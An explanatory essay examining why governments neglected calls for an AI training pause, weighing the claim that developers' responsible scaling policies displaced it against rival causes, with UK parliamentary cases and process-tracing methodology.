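# Why governments neglected an AI pause: explanations other than responsible scaling policies

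## Pauses, responsible scaling policies and the displacement claim

An AI pause is a temporary halt to, or deliberate slowing of, the training of AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. Training is the stage at which a model gains its abilities by processing very large amounts of data. A pause imposed by law or agreed between states is a moratorium. From 2023 on, campaigners and some researchers asked governments to halt or slow training, but governments mostly did not take up the idea. Some campaigners blame responsible scaling policies, safety documents that AI developers began to publish that year. These documents presented continued development under company safeguards as the reasonable course. The critics believe officials accepted this view and gave a pause no further thought.

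### The 2023 letter

The best-known request for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's week-old newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify it. If the companies would not agree to stop, the letter said, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". It said more powerful systems should follow only when people could be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

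This request used an existing product as its threshold, so training would have stopped without anyone finding that a particular model was dangerous. By the signatories' standard, developers would have needed grounds for confidence before going further.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The companies carried on, and no government imposed a moratorium. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop them. He attributed their failure to pause to a "race to the bottom" among technology executives.

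### How a responsible scaling policy works

On 19 September 2023, two days before that interview appeared, the AI developer Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy. A week later ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In such a policy, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. "Scaling" here means raising the capabilities of AI systems beyond what anyone has seen before, whether through larger training runs or better tools and methods.

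In METR's example of biological weapons, the developer tests each new model for the ability to guide a would-be attacker through laboratory work. If a model has that ability, the developer must prevent users from getting such help and prevent anyone from stealing the weights. If it cannot prevent misuse, it may not deploy the model, even among its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is good enough. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR wrote that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

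Anthropic organised its policy into "AI Safety Levels", each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had described the nearer levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

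A scaling policy therefore contains a conditional pause, a commitment to stop only if the developer reaches a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Development continues by default until a test reveals danger, the reverse of the default in the 2023 letter. The policy therefore depends heavily on the quality of the tests, and METR conceded that the science behind them was very new. METR also suggested that in some scenarios a developer might keep scaling instead of pausing if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, provided that it told its board, its employees and the state that continuing was no longer safe.

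### The claim that scaling policies displaced the pause

The displacement claim is a causal chain with four links:

1. From September 2023, developers publish scaling policies.
2. Officials take up the developers' terms in their own documents.
3. The question before officials becomes which safeguards should accompany continued development, and no longer whether development should continue. This way of presenting AI policy is the scaling-policy framing.
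4. A pause drops out of consideration, although nobody has examined and rejected it.

Officials took up the terms, at least in Britain. On its page, METR cited early uses of the phrase by a California state senator and by Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary. On 27 October 2023, days before the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* presented "responsible capability scaling" as a new framework for managing the risks of the most advanced AI. The government had also asked leading companies to describe their policies in nine areas of safety, and responsible capability scaling was listed first in its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023).

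The later links are harder to establish. An official can borrow a phrase from industry without dropping any other option, and the borrowing could not have displaced a pause that officials were never considering. The dates of the documents determine whether the borrowing came early enough to have displaced anything.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signs as Gabe made the fullest statement of the claim in a forum post of October 2023, drawing on their own conversations with politicians, investors and researchers. They wrote that many people who work on AI safety believe a saner world would already have stopped progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human abilities across the board), yet endorse scaling policies far more loudly than they state that belief. They argued that listeners then conclude that only a small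 minority want a stop and that there is an acceptable way to continue, in which case few politicians will choose to stop. Leahy and Gabe also accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of using his company's policy to portray a moratorium as "the most extreme version of an extreme position".

This is thin evidence about governments. Leahy and Gabe were campaigning for a stop, and they named no official who had changed position and no meeting where it happened. Their complaint about wording is easier to check, and it holds up. ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling policies* originally described the policies as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who seek moratoriums and people who think it too early to worry. The group revised the page on 26 October 2023, and the passage is now headed "Broad appeal". METR explained in a footnote that readers had feared theTEXT would seem to offer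 conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even one that could be "achieved globally and reliably". The people who promoted the idea therefore thought the misreading likely enough to revise the text, but this does not show whether any minister or civil servant misread it.

Other critics objected to the name. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) argued that the policies lack basic parts of ordinary risk management, understate the dangers and let companies overstate their commitments. It also called "responsible" misleading for any activity with a 1% chance of causing extinction, and proposed the label "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. Some commenters objected more to "scaling" than to "responsible". One of them observed that a responsible fishing policy is for people who are going to fish. Anyone who uses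 the phrase "responsible scaling policy" has likewise granted that scaling will continue.

Much of the argument in the comments on Leahy and Gabe's post concerned their charge that supporters of scaling policies were lying. One commenter answered that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without deceiving anybody. The answer is fair, but it does not refute the displacement claim, because honest advocates of a second-best policy can still crowd out the best one if officials hear only about the second-best.

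### The replies

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped to draft its policy, replied that scaling policies are a workable form of pause. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop, he argued, must have some condition in mind for ending it. He advised pause advocates to campaign for scaling policies that include that condition. He argued that a company would more readily accept limits on future models than give up the ones it is building now, and that once most of the industry had accepted such limits, a government could easily justify imposing them on the rest. Eventually, developers of the most dangerous systems would have to stop unless they could prove that they understood what their models were doing.

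Hubinger also thought that calls for a pause gave governments nothing definite to enact. That criticism is harsh on the 2023 letter, which specified a threshold and a minimum duration, though it left verification open and gave only a loose standard for resuming. His own plan was also incomplete, because nobody yet knew what test could show that a model capable of seizing control was safe. He wanted the policies to say so openly and leave the test unspecified. The plan also depends on governments, because its voluntary limits don't bind until they become law.

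Paul Christiano supplied much of the thinking behind METR's proposal. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that voluntary policies are no substitute for law but make good law more likely, because regulators can see what companies already do and improve on it, and because the policies lend legitimacy to the idea that serious precautions may be necessary. He would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had believed they made regulation harder. He granted that a durable, enforced global pause that also covered the production of computing hardware would reduce risk further, but he thought it politically and practically difficult. He also shared some of the unease about the name, because "responsible" might give a false sense of security.

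Christiano wrote that he had promoted scaling policies in settings where the most likely alternative was less action. If so, there was no pause for the policies to displace. Critics argued that the alternatives were not fixed, because each time a respected group calls a moratorium unrealistic, it becomes a little less realistic.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, supported both a pause and responsible scaling policies, with qualifications. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) that if everyone shared his view of the risks, the world would pause now, under regulation that covered hardware and new algorithms as well as large training runs. He had doubts about the partial pauses that a campaign might win in practice. Research could move to countries without a ban. A ban on large training runs alone would let chips and better methods accumulate,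 so progress after it ended might be much faster than if nobody had paused. He still thought that a moratorium passed by the US Congress on training runs above the current frontier would probably be good, and that one based on executive orders the next president could cancel would be bad. He liked scaling policies because people who thought the danger was much lower could also support them, which made agreement on a conditional pause more likely than agreement on an immediate one.

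Karnofsky also raised the displacement worry himself, writing that governments might treat scaling policies as sufficient and either refrain from regulating or copy them into law. He judged the risk fairly low. He expected officials to treat the industry's standard as a minimum if there was strong political support for stricter rules. Without that support, he thought a standard that included conditional pauses would still be a gain. This answer takes the amount of political support as given, but Leahy and Gabe's complaint was that scaling policies reduce it.

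Several of these authors had ties to the companies concerned. Hubinger worked for Anthropic. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to its president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Christiano had earlier worked at OpenAI. These ties are a reason for caution about their forecasts of how governments would react, which rest mostly on judgement. They matter less to the claim that the early policies included a commitment to stop, which anyone can confirm by reading the policies.

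That commitment complicates the displacement claim. An official who adopts a whole scaling policy has accepted that some circumstances would justify halting development, which is more than most governments had accepted in 2023. The same document could therefore introduce the idea of a pause to government or displace it, depending on which parts officials copied. Anthropic's own account contains evidence for and against the claim. It credits voluntary frameworks with helping to shape early law, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. But it describes governments as adopting a duty to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is much weaker than a duty to stop. It also attributes the slow pace of government action on safety to a political shift towards competitiveness and economic growth. Neither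 statement is strong evidence, because a company has reasons to claim influence over popular laws and to blame politics for the rest.

### Stop commitments in 2026

Meanwhile, the developers' own commitments to stop have become weaker or more flexible. Anthropic at first promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, but it dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to delay highly capable models only when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safety measures, though it may choose to pause at other times. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, but The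 Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. Both companies have nevertheless paused or delayed some work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused one stage of training for its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. In November, Anthropic delayed a model's release by six weeks, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). That same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asked for laws to slow the pace but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

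### Five rival explanations

Governments might have neglected a pause even if no developer had published a scaling policy. Competition between the United States and China may have persuaded officials in each country that pausing would give the other the lead. Hopes of economic growth may have made officials unwilling to give up investment and productivity to guard against an uncertain danger. Industry lobbyists may have used money and access to officials to keep binding limits off the agenda. The Paris summit of February 2025 may have shifted the focus of international meetings on AI from safety to investment and adoption. Officials may also have doubted that anyone could verify a pause. Without verification, a country that paused would not know whether the others had done the same.

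## What counts as neglecting a pause

The displacement claim and all five explanations address why governments neglected a pause, meaning why they failed to examine it as a policy option. A government that studied a pause and rejected it did not neglect it, even though AI training continued in either case. This distinction matters most for the displacement claim, which is wrong about any government that considered a pause and rejected it, however much influence scaling policies had elsewhere.

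### Five possible responses

A government can respond to the idea of a pause in five ways, each of which leaves a different trace in its papers.

| Response | What a researcher would find | Is it neglect? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | No pause among the options the government set out | Yes |
| Unanswered | Someone put a pause to the government, which replied without taking a position on it | Yes, unless officials examined it in private |
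| Rejected | The government named a pause and gave a reason against it | No |
| Accepted with conditions | The government endorsed stopping if a stated danger appeared without adequate safeguards | Not of a conditional pause, but possibly of an immediate one |
| Deferred | The government would pause, or consider it, once others agreed to | No, if it explained why it had to wait for them |

Governments can neglect a pause by leaving it off their list of options, as Britain did in the impact assessment for its 2023 white paper on AI regulation, where none of the options involved halting training.

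A response counts as a rejection if it names the pause and gives at least one relevant reason. This standard is low, since a minister could meet it in one sentence by calling a pause unenforceable, without showing that anyone had studied enforcement. But if only a published comparison of benefits and drawbacks counted, almost every brief refusal would be classed as neglect, and the displacement claim would be too easy to confirm.

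Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country did the same, according to members of the House of Lords in a transcript on Westminster Brief. A government that took this view would be deferring a pause, and would have considered one at least far enough to name the obstacle.

Each classification applies to one government, on one date, and to one version of a pause. A ministry might reject a six-month halt without ever considering a permanent limit on computing power. Each classification is also based only on the available documents. Officials may have sent ministers an unpublished paper on a pause, so a government that seems to have ignored the idea may have rejected it.

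Governments leave countless things undone, and most of these omissions need no explanation. McConnell and 't Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, count an omission as policy inaction only if the matter was at least potentially within the government's jurisdiction and other plausible interventions were available. They exclude extreme options without precedent, such as abolishing all social services overnight. Letting welfare payments fall behind inflation does count, because the government could plausibly have raised them.

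A pause was borderline plausible in 2023. No government had stopped a general-purpose technology in this way, but tens of thousands of people had signed a letter asking for it, and the request reached the British Parliament within days. Britain also had only partial jurisdiction. It could not order OpenAI to stop training in California, but it could regulate Google DeepMind's work in London. It also had a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and its Foreign Secretary chaired the Council's first briefing on AI in July 2023. McConnell and 't Hart allow for such cases, because a government without the legal power to act may still have diplomatic means. By this test, Britain's silence needs explaining, but researchers would learn almost nothing from the silence of a small state with no leading AI developer and little diplomatic influence.

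### Non-decisions

Political scientists have long argued over how to study issues that never come up for decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) complained that researchers looked for power only where somebody was making a decision. They argued that people also exercise power through "nondecision-making", which means confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

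A non-decision differs from a decision to do nothing. A town council that votes to leave a polluting factory alone has made a decision. If residents never complain because they assume the factory's owner always gets his way, the council has nothing to vote on. Bachrach and Baratz took their own example from a study of a small American town, where the school administrators kept quiet about their grievances, so nobody had to refuse them anything. They kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled issues by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. A civil servant who privately favoured an AI pause but expected colleagues to laugh at it would be in much the same position.

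A government's refusal to pause AI is easier to explain than the absence of a pause from its documents, because a refusal has a date and an author and usually comes with reasons. The reasons may be insincere, but a researcher can check them against what the same people wrote in private or did next. When a published document leaves out a pause, it looks the same whether officials had not heard of the idea, thought it absurd or feared the reaction to it, or whether a lobbyist persuaded a minister to keep it out of a consultation.

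Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a non-decision is invisible, but replied that a researcher can observe the submerged issue and the "mobilization of bias", meaning the values and rules that favour some issues over others, and can then study how the bias affects the issue. With an AI pause, the issue is easy to find because campaigners published it and newspapers covered it. The bias is also easy to find, because ministers talk constantly about innovation and competitiveness. It is harder to show that the bias affected the issue, because a minister who admires innovation may have other reasons for saying nothing about a pause.

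In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) objected that the concept of a non-decision failed to separate covert control from a general bias in the system, and that ordinary analysis of decisions could serve the same purpose. The original article is open to this criticism. Bachrach and Baratz first describe people who manipulate values and procedures, which implies intent, but later require only that the prevailing values and rules stop a grievance from becoming an issue. For the pause, control and bias are rival causes. Lobbyists who quietly kept it off an agenda would be exercising control, while officials who had absorbed the scaling-policy framing, or who took economic growth to be the purpose of AI policy, would be acting on a bias that nobody had to plan. Calling the pause a non-decision therefore describes an outcome without identifying its cause.

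### What British ministers said

British records are a good place to apply these distinctions, because members of both Houses of Parliament raised the idea of a pause with ministers, and the ministers' replies are public.

On 30 March 2023, eight days after the date on the Future of Life Institute's letter, a parliamentarian asked the Foreign Office what plans it had to work with partners at the UN Security Council to pause the development of advanced AI for six months. The Foreign Office replied on 17 April that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). It agreed that working with international partners was fundamental to addressing the risks of AI, but took no position on a six-month pause.

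The remark about the letter was only partly right, because the signatories also wanted governments to step in if the AI laboratories would not stop. It also did not answer the question, which was about the government's plans, not the letter's intended readers.

Paul Scully, a minister in the technology department, made the same remark that day in reply to another question about the letter. His longer answer, also in Parallel Parliament, mentioned doubts about whether some signatures were genuine and concerns among researchers whose work the letter cited. He then described the white paper that the government had published on 29 March, including a new central team to monitor future risks, and said that this was in line with the letter's calls to action. He linked government policy to the letter's secondary requests but did not address the pause requested in its title.

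Both replies belong in the unanswered category. Doubts about signatures are a reason to distrust a petition, but they don't affect whether a pause would work or what its downsides would be. The ministers must have known about the idea, since they were replying to questions about it. Scaling policies cannot have shaped their replies, which came five months before the first such policy.

The Lords debate of 24 July 2023 is much weaker evidence, although it looks similar. According to Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament, Lord Ravensdale moved that the House take note of the development of advanced AI, its risks and possible approaches to regulation. Three peers mentioned the calls for a pause. Lord St John of Bletso did not believe that a moratorium was possible. Lord Skidelsky described the open letter at some length and argued that no state has an incentive to stop funding work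 that promises a military advantage. He said that you do not pause in the middle of a race, that the race itself has to stop, and that only international co-operation could stop it. Lord Clement-Jones observed that a thousand technologists had asked for a moratorium in March and another thousand had called AI a force for good in July.

Viscount Camrose, the minister who closed the debate, did not mention a pause. His speech, which Hansard gives in full, covered the white paper, £100 million for a new taskforce on the most capable models, copyright, jobs, journalism and the coming safety summit. He acknowledged that a superintelligence could put humanity in danger, and said the government was unafraid to take further steps if needed.

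This omission may not mean much. None of the three peers had asked Camrose to support a pause, and two of them had argued that it could not happen under present conditions. The closest request came from the Bishop of Oxford, who asked the government to affirm the precautionary principle as a counterweight to unrestrained development. Camrose answered the bishop's points on ethics but did not mention that principle, and he did not list a pause when he described the government's policy. He had 27 speeches to answer and may simply have kept to the questions that peers had put to him.

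Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, with help from the campaign group ControlAI, put down a formal question for debate on 29 January 2026. He asked the government "what plans they have to bring forward proposals for an international moratorium" (Hansard, 2026) on developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities in every field.

About half of the ten peers who spoke before the minister wanted a moratorium or similar ban, as the Westminster Brief transcript shows. Hunt pointed to a Cold War nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s. He also cited the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. The committee had settled the moral question before the technology arrived, and he wanted the same for superintelligence. Clement-Jones argued that the government's policy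 of regulating how people use AI would fail against a system more intelligent than its regulators. The Bishop of Hereford thought an international moratorium was the only safe course until machines could combine intelligence with wisdom and love, as Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Hereford speaks in debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI* (2026) also reports.

The other peers thought a moratorium unworkable or unwise. One considered it highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, who had consulted colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, believed nobody could enforce it. He instead proposed a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on whether to compel companies to submit their models for testing. The last speaker before the minister feared that a one-sided moratorium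 would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first. Another peer asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress the development of superintelligence.

In Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government without mentioning a moratorium. She said existing bodies regulate AI at the point of use. She praised the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and called this the best way to proceed. She listed Britain's work with international partners and said she could not speculate about legislation. She also said that Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI "is the way that will keep us safest of all".

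That last remark could serve as a reason against a moratorium. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex, read it that way and described the strategy as a way to dismiss Hunt's call. This is a fair reading of the minister's politics. When a minister is asked about plans for a moratorium and describes quite different plans, she is in effect saying that the government has none for a moratorium.

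Her reply still falls short of a rejection. She did not name the option or explain why leading in AI was incompatible with an international agreement to stop short of superintelligence. She did not use Tarassenko's argument about enforcement, although it was available to her. She also did not respond to the request to rule out any plan to suppress superintelligence, which would have been easy to grant if she had come to reject a moratorium. Her reply is therefore better classified as leaving the question unanswered, though the refusal is easy to infer.

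Bachrach and Baratz expected that once an issue that had been kept out of public view became public, its opponents would probably invoke the prevailing bias against it openly. Lloyd did not need to, because the Lords do not vote at the end of a short debate of this kind. Campaigners could therefore get a moratorium onto the order paper without forcing the government to decide anything. The general line was the same five days later, when a minister told the House that the government would legislate where necessary but without stifling innovation, and would keep the country globally competitive (Hansard, 2026). Listeners could infer what this meant for a moratorium, but the minister did not say it explicitly.

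### Hard cases

Three documents or decisions from 2024 and 2026 may be evidence that governments did take up a pause, depending on the kind of pause.

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit. The companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below them.

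This is a conditional pause, and it covers development as well as release. Two governments sponsored the document that contains it, so it is wrong to claim that governments ignored every form of pause. But this was a modest acceptance, because the companies made the promise, set their own thresholds and would judge for themselves whether they had crossed them. Neither government undertook to stop a company that broke its promise, so the clause was not a moratorium. The clause also doesn't show whether either government had considered an immediate halt. It counts against a simple version of the displacement claim, because the language of scaling policies had brought a commitment to stop into a government-sponsored document. It is also consistent with a subtler version, in which officials accepted the conditional promise and felt no need to consider anything stronger.

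In March 2024 a small company called Gladstone AI published a much more drastic proposal, an action plan on the security risks of advanced AI that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone recommended that Congress ban training models with more than a set amount of computing power, and that a new federal agency choose the limit. Developers would need a licence for training runs above a lower limit.

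Whether such a cap counts as a pause depends on how high it is set. A limit far above the largest existing training run would stop nobody for years. Gladstone suggested that the agency might set the cap just above the computing power used for the leading models of the time, which would soon have halted the growth of training runs. A cap at that level would have been a moratorium with no fixed end, since it would have lasted until the agency raised it.

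The plan therefore put a pause before the State Department, but that does not mean the department examined one. The plan carried a disclaimer that its views were Gladstone's, and officials can leave a contractor's recommendation unread. Congress never enacted the cap. Unless internal papers record what officials thought of the proposal, the American case belongs with those in which the government gave no answer. The plan does rule out the explanation that the idea had never come up, at least for the office that commissioned it.

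The third case involved an actual stop. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted in an October article on what it called a de facto licensing system. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, Muhammad Amir wrote in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The models returned on 1 July.

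The order was not a pause, because it took finished models out of use rather than halting or slowing the training of new ones. It also bound only one company, so competitors could carry on. Even so, it changes which options count as plausible. Before June 2026, an American official could have doubted that the government had the power or the will to interrupt a leading AI company at short notice. The order removed much of that doubt, although a power over exports may not extend to training inside the United States.

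Amir draws the opposite lesson, arguing that rivalry between states makes even the most serious proposal for a pause unworkable. He describes that proposal as a co-ordinated slowdown that agreed risk thresholds would trigger, covering only the most capable systems and the few developers able to build them. He cites the June order as part of his evidence, because Anthropic noted that the vulnerability behind it could already be reproduced in rival systems. That is a good argument against stopping one company, but the slowdown he describes would cover its rivals too, so the order is weak evidence that such a slowdown would fail.

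### Matching causes to responses

McConnell and 't Hart distinguish five kinds of inaction by what drives them. Policymakers may calculate that it is better to wait, or that acting would harm another goal. They may believe on principle that the state should stay out. They may give way to powerful opponents whose support they need, or conclude reluctantly that they have no workable tool. Or they may fail to notice the option because it lies outside their frame of reference. The rival explanations for why governments neglected a pause fit this scheme fairly well. A government that puts growth first is calculating or acting on conviction, and one that yields to industry lobbying is giving way to powerful opponents. Doubt about verification is a form of reluctance. The displacement claim, in its purest form, is that a pause no longer falls within policymakers' frame of reference.

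McConnell and 't Hart warn that such motives are open to dispute and can overlap. For example, a minister who gives up in the face of a powerful lobby is both reluctant and calculating. But some causes suit some responses better than others. If a pause never appears among the options, the cause must have acted before anyone drafted them, as a shared assumption or a fear of ridicule might. If a minister avoids a direct question about a pause, ignorance cannot be the cause, and a researcher has to explain why the minister preferred not to argue. Fear of a foreign rival, or doubt that anyone could check compliance, would more naturally lead a government to reject or defer a pause, since both are respectable reasons to give in public. Scaling policies are most likely to have influenced acceptance with conditions, because the promise in the Seoul document is so close to the promises in those policies.

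A single cause is unlikely to explain why British ministers avoided the subject of a pause in 2023 and again in 2026, why their government sponsored a conditional pause in between, and why American officials refused a slowdown outright in September 2026.

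## How evidence separates one cause from another

Process tracing is a way to find out which causes acted on a particular government. The researcher checks the record for the traces each proposed cause should have left. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, teaches the method through a Sherlock Holmes story, with the explanations as suspects and the evidence as clues.

Statistical methods would be of little use here because they compare many similar cases, and only a handful of governments have leading AI developers or much influence over them. All of those governments could read the scaling policies from the day they appeared, so there is no unexposed group for comparison.

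### From an explanation to its traces

A claim such as "scaling policies crowded out the pause" doesn't specify who did what or in what order, so almost any document would fit it. The usual remedy, which Wang (2026) describes in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, is to rewrite the claim as a chain of specific actions by specific people or organisations. Wang borrows an example from Ghana in which a campaign for free health care leads civil society groups to lobby together, the public learns what is wrong with the existing system and demands a better one, officials are persuaded, and the government changes its policy. A researcher can look for evidence of each step separately, for instance in surveys or records of town-hall meetings.

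The displacement claim already has this form, and each of its steps should have left evidence. If officials took up the developers' terms, those terms should appear in official papers after September 2023 and not before. If the question before officials changed, an early draft should cover whether to allow further training, and a later one only which safeguards to require. A pause should be in the early draft and missing from the later one, with no argument against it in between. If competition with China was the cause, officials should have discussed what a rival would do during a pause before the option disappeared.

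*Process-Tracing Research Designs* (Ricks and Liu, 2018) turns process tracing into a checklist. The researcher states the main explanation and its rivals, draws up a timeline, and sketches how each cause would have led to the outcome. For each important moment, the researcher then asks what else could plausibly have happened and what would have followed. After these steps, the researcher collects evidence, first for the main explanation and then for its rivals. Leaving the evidence until last matters because someone who starts with the documents can easily fit a story to whatever turns up.

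Timing alone can rule out some causes. For example, the British ministers' replies of April 2023 came too early for scaling policies to have shaped them.

### The four tests

Evidence differs in what it can prove. Collier sorts it into four tests by whether an explanation must pass the test to stand (passing is necessary) and whether passing is enough to establish the explanation (passing is sufficient). Suppose a cake has vanished from a shared kitchen and you suspect a flatmate called Tom.

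| Test | Is passing necessary? | Is passing sufficient? | Evidence against Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | Tom loves chocolate cake |
| Hoop | Yes | No | Tom was at home that afternoon |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | Tom has the cake's icing all over his sleeve |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | A camera that filmed the cake all afternoon shows Tom eating it alone |

Suppose Tom is suspected of eating a cake one afternoon. If he was away all afternoon, he is innocent, but if he was at home, he remains a suspect along with everyone else who was there. Icing on his sleeve would nearly prove that he ate it, while a clean sleeve would prove little, because he may have used a fork. Film of the cake being eaten would show whether Tom or one of the others did it.

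A minister's praise for Anthropic's policy is straw-in-the-wind evidence that scaling policies displaced a pause. Whether officials knew about scaling policies before they dropped a pause is a hoop test, because policies they had never heard of could not have swayed them. A memo in which an official drops a pause because scaling policies already cover the risk would be smoking-gun evidence. Doubly decisive evidence is rare, and Ricks and Liu warn that most of what researchers gather will be straw-in-the-wind evidence.

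Collier cautions against applying the categories rigidly, because the strength of a clue depends on what the researcher already believes. In the Holmes story, one suspect seems too timid to have struck a savage blow. A reader who thinks timid men never do such things will treat this as a failed hoop test and clear him, while one who thinks they occasionally do will treat it as a straw-in-the-wind test that only weakens the case against him. Researchers could disagree in the same way about whether a British official's use of the phrase "responsible capability scaling" shows that the official had accepted the developers' view or only that the phrase was in fashion.

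Ruling out other explanations identifies a cause only if the list of possible causes is complete and the causes did not act together. Neither condition can safely be assumed for governments' neglect of an AI pause. Ruling out lobbying, for example, would not show that responsible scaling policies were the cause.

Neglect also leaves fewer traces than a law or a war, because it is something that did not happen. Nina Tannenwald faced the same difficulty when she asked why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the first Gulf War. She argued that a moral taboo had developed after 1945. *Teaching Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) includes an exercise that pairs her study with a fierce objection from another political scientist, Nathaniel Beck. Beck wrote that policymakers tell stories about their decisions, and that nobody can study the real causes of non-use. The exercise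 also points students to officials who opposed the taboo and complained about it. Their testimony is harder to dismiss, because people have little reason to invent a constraint they resent. If an official who wanted a pause complained that colleagues kept pointing to scaling policies, that testimony would be similarly credible.

### When evidence for one cause counts against another

Icing on Tom's sleeve clears his flatmates only if one person ate the whole cake. The political scientist Sherry Zaks made this point about process tracing in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* (2017). She argued that existing guidance covered only explanations that exclude one another, which she called "exceedingly rare" in social science, and she distinguished four relationships between rival explanations.

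Two explanations are mutually exclusive if they cannot both be true. For example, a government's officials cannot have dropped a pause after reading a scaling policy if they had already dropped it before any such policy existed. Evidence for either explanation is therefore evidence against the other.

Coincident explanations describe causes that work independently towards the same outcome. A technology ministry might rely on scaling policies while a finance ministry separately opposes anything that could slow growth. Collier notes that confirming one such cause does not test the other, so proof that the technology ministry relied on scaling policies would leave the finance ministry's role as uncertain as before.

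Explanations are congruent when their causes interact to produce the outcome. Officials who feared China might have welcomed scaling policies because these let them appear careful without slowing anyone down. Evidence that they embraced the policies would then do little to weaken the competition explanation, and might even support it.

An inclusive explanation contains another explanation and adds to it. If companies wrote scaling policies partly to prevent binding limits, then displacement was one method of industry lobbying. A memo that cited a scaling policy would support both explanations, and only evidence about the companies' motives could show whether the wider one, lobbying, was right.

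Zaks tested her scheme on a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France over territory on the upper Nile. She found that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once she worked out how the rival explanations were related. Most explanations for why governments neglected a pause can be true together, so a researcher who treats them as mutually exclusive will overestimate how much each piece of evidence shows.

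Some critics who make the displacement claim mean that governments would have examined a pause if scaling policies had never appeared. This version of the claim cannot be true if fear of China alone would have kept a pause off the agenda.

### Starting, sustaining and overdetermining causes

Neglect can last for years, and its original cause may not be what sustains it. A cause that arises later can keep it going after the first has disappeared.

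A cause cannot have started neglect that began before it. Where neglect began in the spring of 2023, as it seems to have done in Britain, scaling policies and the Paris summit could only have sustained it. Rivalry with China, hopes of growth and doubts about verification were all old enough to have started it. A sustaining cause can still matter a great deal, because officials who ignore a new idea in its first month may simply be slow, and many ideas get a proper hearing later. If scaling policies prevented that later hearing, the displacement claim would be right about most of the period since 2023.

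Several causes may also have been present at once, each enough on its own, which philosophers call overdetermination. If a shop's owner is ill on a public holiday, either the illness or the holiday would be enough to keep the shop closed. The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. The shop would still have been closed if only one of the two had been absent, so the test wrongly rules out both. The philosopher James Woodward, whose work Wang draws on, therefore restricts the test to cases without overdetermination.

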